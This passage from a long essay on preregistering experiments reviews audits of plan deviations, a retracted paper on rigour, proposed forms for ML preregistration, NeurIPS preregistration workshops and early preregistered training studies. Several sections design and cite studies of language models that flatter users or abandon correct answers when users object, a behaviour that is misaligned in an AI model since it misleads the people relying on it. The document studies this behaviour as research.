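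The evidence for the plan's apparent benefit is weaker than this suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered that part of their analysis, and the difference disappeared at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also did not differ significantly from trials without preregistration, so the difference may partly reflect something unusual about authors who registered without a plan. Brodeur and colleagues add that a benefit seen among researchers who chose to write plans might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

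Their data do show that a registration can commit researchers to very little. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations listed outcomes as broad as "health outcomes", which would cover almost anything the researchers later chose to measure.

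### Departures from the plan

A detailed plan can restrain researchers only if they follow it or readers learn where they did not. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked every article that received a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis.

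Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans throughout and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues gave studies with vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so the true number of deviations could be higher.

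They did not assess whether any deviation changed a study's conclusions, and they stress that deviations are not proof of abuse. Some researchers had made changes that reviewers asked for, and others thought the missing details were too trivial to report. One team openly reported testing 81 children instead of the planned 80. When researchers discover a flaw in their plan, changing it is better than following it.

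Claesen and colleagues also cite audits from other fields. Heirene and colleagues found undisclosed deviations in 13 of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, though later plans were more specific and authors followed them more closely. Ofosu and Posner examined 93 plans in economics and political science. More than a third of the resulting papers departed from the planned hypotheses, and 18% tested hypotheses outside the plan, usually without disclosure. If readers rarely compare papers with plans, authors have little reason to worry that undisclosed changes will be noticed.

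### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether careful methods make new social science findings more replicable. Its authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading promoter of preregistration. The team reported that 86% of their replications succeeded and credited large samples, preregistration and similar practices, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), a blog post that quotes an early critique. The team also said they had preregistered all their analyses.

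In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), Jessica Hullman searched the project's public files. A 2018 plan described an analysis that appeared in the appendix of the project's paper, and a 2019 plan described exploratory analyses that were not in the paper. Neither plan seemed to contain the main analysis of replicability, and the team added the files for it about a year after the second plan.

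Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, explain that the project's registered hypothesis was a "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon could make it weaker in later studies. The results did not support this. The project's researchers moved most of that analysis to the supplement and built the article around replicability, using measures they had not registered. Their measure of replicability also counted laboratories' replications of their own findings.

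The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, which Hullman quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), lists the missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hill (2024) reported in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors said they were embarrassed by their "elementary errors".

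The study's design could not have settled whether the practices improve replicability, so the retraction does not show that they fail to. Bak-Coleman, Devezer and Hullman could establish what the team had planned because the public record included dated files. But the claim of preregistration had already passed peer review, and it was exposed only when critics searched those files.

### What carries over to AI experiments

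These percentages don't transfer directly to AI, where many papers report no significance test and positive results can't be counted in the same way. But AI researchers have much the same opportunity to select which results to report, and a registration that lists "misalignment" as its outcome is as vague as one that lists "health outcomes".

Machine learning researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the step size. Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers state in advance which settings they will search or how they will choose them. They also recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat the work under every reasonable combination of choices and report when the conclusion holds. This is feasible for small models and addresses a weakness of preregistration, which tests only the combination the team registered.

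When experiments are inexpensive to repeat, researchers can also check a surprising result by running them again. If the team with twenty independent measures of flattery picks one that came out positive and tests it again at the 5% level on newly trained models, its chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. Heart researchers can't repeat a years-long trial to check whether a secondary outcome was a fluke. However, new seeds only guard against luck in training, and if the prompts or the grader are flawed, the same error will appear every time.

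A time stamp is also less convincing when an experiment is quick to run. A team can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, look at the result and register it as a prediction the next day. In a long clinical trial, a registration dated before the first patient enrols is much harder to fake.

Experiments on the largest models are more like the heart trials, because a training run is so expensive that even the developers can seldom repeat it. A measure chosen after the run may never be tested on a second one, so naming it beforehand is more valuable than it is for small models. But one run can't show how much the outcome would vary with another seed, so a correct prediction might be partly luck.

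AI research has no compulsory register. After 2000, every large heart trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample was registered, whether or not its investigators favored registration. AI teams that register do so voluntarily, so any comparison with other teams will have the same self-selection problem as in psychology. A voluntary register also doesn't show how many unregistered experiments a laboratory ran and left unpublished.

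## What should be written down before a model is trained?

Psychologists usually file one plan before they collect any data. A single plan works poorly for model building, because researchers make many of their choices along the way. They train several candidates, see which does best, adjust the settings and train again.

### Two forms instead of one

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training set, compare them on the validation set, and test the best one once on the test set. They can move between training and validation as often as they like. But if they see the test score, adjust the model and test again, the new score no longer shows how well the model would handle new data.

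To file a plan before training, a team would have to name a model it has not yet found. Jessica Hullman calls this "needlessly restrictive" in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. A plan filed just before the test would come too late, because by then the team could have changed the question. Suppose a team wants to predict how often people will re-post a social media message. It can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a message will get at least ten re-posts, because few messages do, but its predictions of the number of re-posts explain only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both during training could publish the first result and drop the second without opening the test set.

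*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes two forms. On the first, completed before training, the team records its research question, the outcome it will predict, the information it will predict from, how it will build the training and test sets, its metrics, and its baselines (the simpler methods it will compare the model with). The team may check the data for missing values before completing this form, but not for correlations with the outcome. On the second, completed after validation and before opening the test set, the team records the method it chose, the seed, the hyperparameters, the computing budget, whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and what has changed since the first form.

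Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Several students needed reminders to commit to one approach. Without them, they would probably have tried more than one and kept whichever did best in training. One student had planned to fill in missing answers with the mean, and kept to that plan even after deciding that the most common value would be better.

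The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was disappointing. Three of the six described adjusting the model and testing it again, although they had just heard why they shouldn't. Their answers show that people can fill in the forms without understanding their purpose. Hullman, who helped design the forms, concludes that "it's still an honor system". The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the forms make results more accurate.

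### Question lists for language research

The two forms are written for studies that aim to predict something accurately. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer drafted separate preregistration lists for the main kinds of study in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration.

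| Type of study | Examples of questions to answer beforehand |
|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | What are the hypotheses? Which data, hardware and parameter settings will you use? How well do you already know the data? |
| Reproduction of earlier work | What margin of error counts as success? How much time will you spend? Will you contact the original authors? |
| Analysis of a body of text | How will you sample the texts? When will you stop collecting? |
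| New dataset | What is it for, and what properties should it have? |
| Literature survey | Which search engines and queries will you use? Which papers will you exclude? |
| Human evaluation | Who will judge the outputs, with what training, and what will they see? |
| Error analysis | What counts as an error? Which errors do you expect? |

Language researchers often work with public datasets they know well, so they can rarely register a plan before any data exist. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think it is usually enough to register before the system produces its outputs and anyone scores them. Statisticians who run simulations also generate their own data, and the Center for Open Science offers a preregistration form for such studies in *Introducing the simulation studies preregistration template*.

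### The case against

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) with a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who is sceptical of it. In the dialogue, reviewers must approve each plan, as in a registered report, so Socart's worry about reviewers' time doesn't apply to a plan that a team deposits without review.

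Medical researchers can register a trial before the first patient enrols, but Søgaard and colleagues see no equally clear starting point in language research. A researcher could explore a familiar dataset, notice a pattern and then register it as a prediction. In their paper, which is written as a dialogue, one speaker would require new data, and the other replies that few papers introduce any. This is less of a problem for training experiments, because each run produces new data and has a definite start. But a team could still notice a pattern in a pilot run and then register it as a prediction, so the plan has to report any pilot runs.

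Socart also points out that many good projects begin without a hypothesis. For example, researchers studying a multilingual model found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures, but they could hardly have known beforehand which similarities would matter. Zeny answers that researchers needn't register exploratory work. Socart fears that registration will become a mark of prestige, and that supervisors will steer students away from exploring. That could happen, and only reviewers who value work labelled as exploratory can prevent it.

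Socart even defends some HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). In one example, Ann and Bob both expect one technique to beat its rivals, and both find that another does better. Ann reports the winner as if she had predicted it, while Bob keeps adding datasets until his favourite comes out ahead. Ann does less harm than Bob, but she could publish the same finding and say that it surprised her. Other researchers search old papers for a hypothesis that fits their result, then present it as the one they set out to test. A dated plan lets readers check whether they had planned to test that hypothesis.

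Socart doubts that registration would make negative results much easier to publish, because one success shows that a technique can help, but one failure doesn't show that it never will. This is a good argument about claims that something can work, but an explanation of why a particular model flatters is more specific. If the explanation predicts that the rate of flattery will fall by ten points after a particular change to the data, and the rate doesn't move, that result counts against it.

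Socart also suspects that researchers will register only safe predictions and skew the analysis to defend predictions they have made publicly. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on this. A team can reduce this pressure by registering what several rival explanations predict, so that no result is embarrassing.

Preregistration might also encourage flag-planting, where one researcher claims an idea by registering it and another gives up their own study as a result. Private registration avoids this. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, the Open Science Framework keeps a plan private for up to four years, and the AsPredicted registry keeps it private indefinitely. Two teams may then unknowingly do the same study, but that gives readers a replication.

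Søgaard and colleagues argue that mistakes in language research usually do little damage, because others can quickly repeat the work and correct them. They would require preregistration only where errors could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications, and perhaps for training very large language models. This is reasonable for small experiments if somebody does repeat them, but few people can repeat a very large training run.

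### What training adds to the plan

Van Miltenburg and colleagues' list for engineering experiments covers parameter settings, but not seeds, checkpoints or crashed runs. A training plan needs all three.

The plan should first state what the seed changes. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used five seeds per condition. Each seed set the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training data, but the data stayed the same, so the spread between runs doesn't measure how much a newly generated dataset would have changed the result. Using the same seed also doesn't always make a run repeatable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors.

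The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between them:

seeds per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference the team wants to detect. The constants give a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), σ was about 4.4 percentage points. Detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds per group, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Changing the seed affected the score more than any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested.

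Teams usually estimate σ from a small pilot, so the number of seeds they calculate from it is rough. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated σ from six runs and calculated that one comparison would need 94 seeds, but warned that such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Extra measurements on one run can't replace extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements. Testing a model on thousands of prompts gives a precise figure for that model, but doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

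The plan must also specify when training will stop and which checkpoint will be tested. In the warmth experiments described earlier, the researchers tested each model after two passes through the data, because its answers became only slightly warmer after that. This rule depends on warmth, not on the errors they wanted to study, and a team could write down a similar rule before training. Picking the checkpoint that flattered users most would exaggerate the effect.

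Bell and Kampman advise researchers to keep pilot experiments separate from the final test. The plan should therefore list the pilot runs and their results, and the team should leave those runs out of the final count. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during pre-training, the researchers reserved three seeds for a later replication before training on them, and have not looked at the results. Each group of runs should also get the same hyperparameter search. Hullman notes that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, which makes the method look better than it is.

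The plan also needs rules for failed runs, or a team could dismiss a disappointing run as a technical fault. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), a bug stopped a set of runs before they had completed any training, and the researchers fixed it and restarted them, which was harmless. But they discovered only after computing the results that another model had learned nothing from its smallest training sets. Its predictions were 99–100% identical to the untrained version's. A plan can guard against this by stating what evidence will show that a run has trained, such as a fall in its loss.

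The rule for handling failed checks, incomplete runs and deviations from the plan should not depend on whether the result supports the hypothesis. *Natural Ungrokking* classes a prediction as "unscoreable" if a check on the measurement or the intervention fails, and never later counts it as a success or a failure. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, a run that never reached its target still counts as evidence that reaching it takes at least as much data as the run used. Under the stricter rule in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), after any recorded deviation from the plan, the researchers may describe their results but not present them as confirmed.

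### What a time stamp proves

A team can prove that it has not altered its plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before the run. The most common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and constructing a second file with the same string is impractical. The team releases the plan after the run, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. *Before the Word* (2026) used hashes to freeze its plan, scripts and test items before taking any measurements.

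The hash contains no date, so readers have to get the date from the place where the team posted it. Version-control software such as Git labels each saved version, or commit, with a hash and a date, but the date comes from the author's own computer and is easy to fake. A public commit is more convincing if an independent service recorded when it arrived. The open AI project Marin announces its experiments in public issues for the same reason. *What Does a Harness Repair?* used a hash, a commit and a registration made with the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026.

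Some researchers also use a hash to guard against their own careless changes. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* (2026) gives a short script that stores the plan's hash and prevents the experiment from starting if the plan no longer matches it. This does not stop someone from editing the plan and storing a new hash.

None of these methods shows that the team had not already run the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem with finished models, where extra runs are so cheap that searching for a good result can become routine and invisible. A time stamp also doesn't show that the team filed only one plan. A team could post three hashes, one for each explanation of flattery, and later reveal only the plan whose prediction came true. Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that nobody can prevent this kind of fraud. It is harder if plans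 are public from the start, because readers would see that they contradict each other. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial suggested automatically logging every step of data preparation and training. A complete log would reveal earlier runs.

### A registration for the flattering model

Suppose a company's finished model flatters users in 40% of test conversations, and the company wants to know whether the raters, the earlier training or a reward for politeness caused this.

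As in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the answer can depend on the measure, so the company should choose one before training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three tests to three open models before and after training on preferences. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the open model OLMo 3, which gave up 32% of its correct answers when a user objected, up from 12% before training. When the user also named a wrong answer, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after training.

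The company therefore registers 2,000 fixed prompts, a fixed grading model and written definitions of flattery and warmth. Next it needs a change to the ratings for which the three explanations imply different results. It draws three sets of 10,000 comparisons from its ratings, using only pairs whose answers differ in both warmth and flattery. The warmer answer may also be the more flattering one.

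| Winning answer | Control set | Flattery-neutral set | Warmth-neutral set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer and more flattering | 3,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Warmer but less flattering | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Cooler but more flattering | 2,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Cooler and less flattering | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Share won by the more flattering answer** | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| **Share won by the warmer answer** | 60% | 60% | 50% |

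Of the two traits, raters still prefer only warmth in the flattery-neutral set and only flattery in the warmth-neutral set. The 60% figure is realistic because the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the untied comparisons in the real collection with the widest gap.

Writing the plan forces the company to make the politeness explanation more precise. Why should rewarding warmth increase flattery if the ratings no longer favour flattery? *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests an answer. When training pushes only weakly towards higher reward,

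change in flattery ≈ strength of the push × covariance of flattery and reward

The covariance is positive if the starting model's more flattering answers also tend to earn more reward. If its warm answers are usually flattering too, rewarding warmth will increase both warmth and flattery. The company can estimate the covariance before training, but it still needs to do the training run, because when training optimizes more strongly for reward, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can reverse the predicted change in flattery.

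It then registers what each explanation predicts. In these predictions, "lower" means a flattery rate at least 10 points below the control models' rate, and "same" means a rate within 5 points of it.

| Explanation | Model before any ratings | Flattery-neutral models | Warmth-neutral models | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters liked flattery | Lower | Lower | Same | Flattery-neutral models match the control |
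| The model already flattered | Same | Same | Same | The model before any ratings flatters clearly less than the control |
| By-product of politeness | Lower | Same | Lower | Warmth-neutral models match the control |

A 10-point fall is a bold prediction, because the company is changing only a modest preference in the ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, training specifically for warmth raised the error rate by 11 points when users stated false beliefs.

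In the plan, the company discloses ten pilot runs on the control set, which gave the 40% average and a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds. Nobody has yet measured the model from before the ratings or trained a model on either of the other two sets. The company will train 16 new models on each set, 48 in all, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for each difference from the control. It will call a rate lower if the whole interval is more than 5 points below the control, the same if the whole interval is within 5 points of the control, and undecided otherwise.

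With 16 seeds per set, the company would detect a true 10-point fall about 97% of the time and correctly conclude that nothing changed about 93% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 6 points, those chances drop to about 75% and 49%. Showing that nothing changed is harder than detecting a large fall, and each explanation predicts no change in at least one case.

Every run makes one pass through its data with the hyperparameters from the pilot, and only the last checkpoint counts. If a machine crashes, the company repeats the run with the same seed. It will not add seeds after seeing results. A run is unscoreable if its reward did not rise in training or if its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by more than 3 points. A set with more than two unscoreable runs gets no verdict.

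Blank and colleagues' work shows why the accuracy check matters. They trained models to prefer a strong model's answers to a weak model's, and then swapped the two. The swap cut the rate of giving in to users from 35% to 0.6%. But accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell from 56% before preference training to 39%, partly because the model often ran out of space before giving an answer. A fall in flattery could likewise come from a broader change in how a model answers.

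If both altered sets reduce flattery, the raters and politeness explanations may each be partly right. If the model flattered much less before the ratings but neither altered set makes a difference, all three explanations fail. Blank and colleagues' results suggest how that could happen. In their data, the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), yet training on these pairs made the model give in to users more. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from one particular model and the rejected answer from a much less sycophantic one. These pairs accounted for most of the increase, so the first model's sycophancy seems to have been passed on through text that looked neutral. If the company proposed this explanation after seeing its own results, it would need a new registration and new runs to test it.

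## What happened when machine learning workshops reviewed papers before the experiments?

Between 2019 and 2021, three workshops accepted machine learning papers before their authors had run the main experiments. João Henriques, Samuel Albanie and Luca Bertinetto helped organise all three. They called the format preregistration, but these were registered reports like those in psychology, because reviewers judged and accepted each plan in advance.

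### Why the organisers wanted a new format

The first trial took place at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision. Computer vision researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard public tests. The call for papers, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (Henriques, Albanie and colleagues, 2019), argued that reviewers are tempted to favour papers that slightly raise the best benchmark score, and so reject good ideas at an early stage. Authors respond by adding unrelated improvements until they beat the record, which makes it hard to tell how much the main idea contributed.

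The organisers also complained that negative results stay unpublished, so several groups waste time on the same failed idea. Their third reason was that the usual way of publishing doesn't separate proposing a hypothesis from confirming it. Separating the two by planning in advance gives readers better reason to believe the stated false-alarm rate. The organisers wrote that it would raise the statistical significance of results, but a plan can't make an effect more significant.

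### From proposal to results paper

The second and third trials were workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020), authors submitted a paper with no results but with a protocol to follow after acceptance. They had to argue for their idea from theory or published evidence, and reviewers assessed the argument and the experimental design.

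The organisers' site for the 2021 workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes two rounds of review. For the first, authors submitted up to five pages, without experimental results, by 19 September. Reviewers had eight days, authors could reply in early October, and decisions followed on 22 October. Authors presented their proposals at the workshop on 13 December, then had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), with about four more pages for the experiments. The second review was narrower and was meant to check that authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete the experiments they had proposed.

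### How many plans led to results

The 2019 trial was small. The computer vision bibliography VisionBib lists seven papers in *Journals starting with prer*, and five of them are in the open-access proceedings, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019). Authors had 11 weeks for their experiments.

The 2020 workshop led to 23 results papers, published in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021). One of the eight contributed talks at the workshop has no paper in the volume, so at least one project did not complete the process.

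In 2021, the organisers accepted ten proposals, probably about a third of those they received, since the accepted proposals' numbers run up to 29. Only three results papers followed, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* in the dblp bibliography.

The other seven proposals may have led to papers elsewhere, or the researchers may have run out of time or lost interest after disappointing results. The format did little to keep researchers from dropping out after a disappointing result. By then they had already received their reviews and presented their idea, and they would have gained little more by writing up a failure. If failed experiments went unpublished more often than successful ones, the published papers give too favorable an impression, as they do in medicine. Here, though, the site lists all ten accepted proposals, so anyone can see which results are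 missing.

### How often the ideas worked

The abstracts of the 23 papers from 2020 allow a rough count of outcomes.

| Outcome reported in the abstract | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 7 | An object tracker clearly beat its rivals on two newer benchmarks |
| Mixed | 3 | A method for converting 3D shape models worked, but an added feature did not make the shapes more accurate |
| Negative or inconclusive | 6 | A video generator kept producing too little variety |
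| Not stated | 7 | A study of how to choose among four training algorithms describes only its aims |

Of the 16 papers that state an outcome, nine (56%) were negative or mixed. Even if the other seven papers were all successes, 39% of the volume would still be negative or mixed. Some of these classifications are judgement calls. For example, one team set out to study gaps in the internal representations of certain language models and found that large-scale gaps may not exist, which counts as mixed here.

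Seven of the 16 papers reported favourable results. This matches the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found for registered reports in psychology, but probably by coincidence, because with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 67%. There was also no comparison group of ordinary workshop papers, so we can't tell how much the format reduced the share of favourable results, if at all.

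Researchers at these workshops often registered predictions that failed, although the sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue suspected that researchers would register only safe ones. They still wanted to set records, and one paper on video generation announced a new best score.

### Four plans and what became of them

*Choosing the first images to label.* Active learning is a way to reduce how many examples people need to label. Researchers train a model on a small labelled set, the initial pool, use it to pick which examples people should label next, then retrain it and repeat. The initial pool is usually a random sample. In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) proposed instead choosing images that another model found difficult, or sampling from every cluster of similar images. They predicted that models starting from these pools would make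 fewer errors, and that the advantage would shrink as people labelled more images.

The results paper lists the changes to the plan. The team replaced three of the five planned ways of choosing the pool with two newer, stronger ones. It ran each main experiment three times instead of five, tested seven of the ten planned rules for picking later images, and dropped an experiment that mixed easy and difficult images. It made these cuts mainly because of computing time, as one run of one rule on the largest dataset took more than 100 hours. The team also added a control that picked all later images at random.

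The new pools were mostly no better than random ones. The exception was a pool of images that a simple network, a variational autoencoder, reconstructed poorly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, models that started from this pool were about 11 percentage points behind at first but finished ahead in six of seven comparisons. This did not happen on the other three datasets in the main experiments, and the team called the overall result inconclusive.

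Chandra and colleagues then considered whether the autoencoder had favoured difficult classes, which might explain the result. Four of the ten classes it picked most often were also among the ten that the final model classified worst. The researchers thought this overlap was too small to support a conclusion. But by chance the two lists would share one class on average, and four or more only about 0.8% of the time, so the idea is worth testing on new runs.

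Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) asked whether a model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, would resist adversarial examples. They predicted that three of its features would help: a very wide layer of cells, a lasting weakening of some connections, and sparse wiring. Their plan specified the datasets, the attacks and their strength, and several checks for attacks that fail only because of a technical fault.

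None of the three features made a significant difference. Wider networks were slightly more robust, but not against the more advanced attack at high strength. Preliminary results had suggested that weakening connections might help, but the full experiment found no significant benefit, although it used only two seeds.

Liu and colleagues described their question as "betting on both sides". If the cerebellum's features protected the model against adversarial examples, engineers could copy them, and if not, neuroscientists should expect to find adversarial examples in real brains. Either result was worth publishing, so the study suited review before the experiments. But the inference about real brains is weak, because the model was a two-layer network that classified pictures and represented the weakening of connections by subtracting a running average. It could be vulnerable for reasons that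 don't apply to a real cerebellum, and preregistration doesn't address that problem.

In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) studied networks whose connections keep changing as the network performs a task. Each change follows a Hebbian rule, which depends on the activity of the two units that the connection joins. In earlier work, every connection had its own rule. The team predicted that making connections share a smaller set of rules would make the rules more general and help the network cope with new conditions, such as a walking robot with longer legs.

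The team planned to test seven degrees of sharing on two tasks, with five variants of each. The lowest degrees needed too much memory. At the first degree the team tried, the networks learned almost nothing. The simulated robot in its standard form covered an average distance of 0, compared with 928 when each connection had its own rule. The team then tried the other degrees only on the standard robot, where they also failed, and tested a single degree on the second task, car racing. The team departed from the plan to look for the fault, and labelled this work as post-hoc analysis. Changing the algorithm that adjusts the rules raised the distance to 555, still well short of 928.

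Palm and colleagues conclude that the results do not support their hypothesis. The results hardly count against it either, because there is no way to test how well a network would adapt to a new version of a task it can't learn. In parallel work, Risi and Pedersen started with one rule per connection and repeatedly merged similar ones. This approach needed far fewer rules and improved performance in unseen conditions. The original plan would have been better if it had specified that failed training runs did not count for or against the hypothesis.

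Owen Lockwood and Mei Si tested networks that combined ordinary and quantum computing on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. According to *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they tried 12 designs and none learned to play. They suspected the networks were too small, since these had about 10,000 parameters and the ordinary network they used for comparison had about a million.

This explanation was offered only after the failure, and later work makes it less convincing. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) reports a hybrid network that solved Pong and performed about as well as an ordinary network on Breakout. Rescaling the rewards and adjusting the final layer's learning rate could make a notable difference. Size may still have contributed to the earlier failure, but the registered experiment could not separate its effect from that of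 poor settings, because all 12 designs were small.

### Speed, scooping and the need to iterate

The workshops reviewed proposals quickly, although many people object that advance review is too slow for machine learning. In 2019, experiments could start three weeks after the deadline for proposals, and in 2021 authors had a decision within five weeks. The full 2021 cycle took seven and a half months from the first deadline to the last. Van Miltenburg and colleagues favour registered reports partly because they could support "slow science". A cycle that long is tolerable for a study of small models, but a company about to train a large one is unlikely to wait for a workshop's annual deadline.

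Workshops of this size could find reviewers. The 2021 site lists more than 60, including at least a dozen authors from the earlier trials. Those authors already liked the idea enough to try it, so a large conference might find it harder to recruit.

The trials provide little evidence about scooping. The 2021 proposals were public for nearly five months before the results were due, so rivals could have copied them, but the proceedings don't record whether anyone did. A dated public proposal does at least show who had the idea first.

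The need to iterate was a more serious problem, because a new method rarely works on the first attempt and a fixed plan may test only that attempt. The Hebbian and Atari studies both failed, but related methods worked in Pedersen and Risi's parallel research and in the 2024 Atari study. In another 2020 paper, a method for correcting a network's predictions about mechanical systems did not significantly improve them, but the team had already identified changes that might.

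Bell and Kampman propose registering how researchers will choose their settings, which would leave some room to adjust. They also suggest running preliminary experiments. The workshops asked for proposals without experimental results, although the cerebellum team mentioned some preliminary findings when explaining its plan. A short pilot would probably have shown that the networks with shared rules could not learn, before anyone reviewed a plan to test how well they generalised. A future workshop could reasonably let authors include evidence that a new method trains at all.

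This objection is weaker for studies that try to explain what training produces. A team that wants to know why a model flatters its users can train it with an established method and change only the data. Most of the 2020 papers asked whether a new method worked, so they offer little direct experience with such studies. One of the closest papers examined image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. It found that some classes, such as cats, remained much more vulnerable than others, and that this kind of training tended to widen the gap. The abstract leaves the cause as an open question.

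### After 2021

The organisers seemed optimistic before the last workshop. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 edition a successful pilot in *The pre-registration workshop* and mentioned several requests to repeat it. The programme included a 15-minute panel on the 2020 authors' experiences, and the opening talk summarised positive and negative results from previous years, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021). These were the closest thing to a survey of participants in either NeurIPS programme, but a short panel can't show how typical the speakers' experiences were.

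dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021. It is unclear why the series ended. The fall from 23 results papers to three suggests that authors' interest was a problem, but the organisers may simply have moved on to other work.

In 2026, NeurIPS encouraged a different kind of check by inviting studies that reproduce published claims or test whether they hold more generally. These studies can expose a lucky result, but they start from what the original researchers chose to publish.

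Some researchers now register their plans without advance review. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) cites the NeurIPS workshops as a forerunner, but its plans are simply text files committed to a public repository before each pilot. Each test depends on one headline measure named in the file. This avoids the wait for reviewers, but nobody outside the team has to criticise the design while it can still be changed, and no journal has promised to publish the result if the idea fails.

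## What have preregistered training experiments found?

Four studies from 2026 registered hypotheses about what training does and then trained models to test them. All four report their failed predictions. Most of the predictions were only that an effect would appear. A few tested one explanation of an effect against another, and these failed more often.

### How much a pilot leaves to test

Children who hear a new word usually assume it names something they have no word for yet, a bias called mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models acquire this bias from text alone, using about four million words of speech to American children. In the main test, a text introduces a cup and a book, labels one of them a cup, and breaks off after "this is a". A model with the bias should then assign a lower probability to "cup", because that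 name is already taken.

In a pilot with a single model, the opposite happened for all six pairs of nouns. Naming the cup made "cup" more probable, an effect called repetition priming. In another test in the pilot, the model preferred a new made-up word to a familiar noun for seven of eight items when the text mentioned no familiar object, but for only two of eight when it did. Such a preference would look like mutual exclusivity, but the model seemed to favour made-up words simply because another one had just appeared.

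Cacioli then registered four hypotheses with the Open Science Framework before training any more models. The new experiment used three model sizes and three lengths of training, with five seeds for each of the nine combinations. Every hypothesis had to hold in all nine.

| Registered hypothesis | What the pilot had shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a noun makes it more probable in most cases | 6 of 6 pairs | Held in all nine cells (85–100% of cases) |
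| The preference for made-up words is at least as strong without a familiar object | 7 of 8 items against 2 of 8 | Held in all nine cells |
| Priming grows with every repetition in most cases | No reported result | Held in eight of nine cells |
| No cell shows mutual exclusivity | Follows from the first hypothesis | Held |
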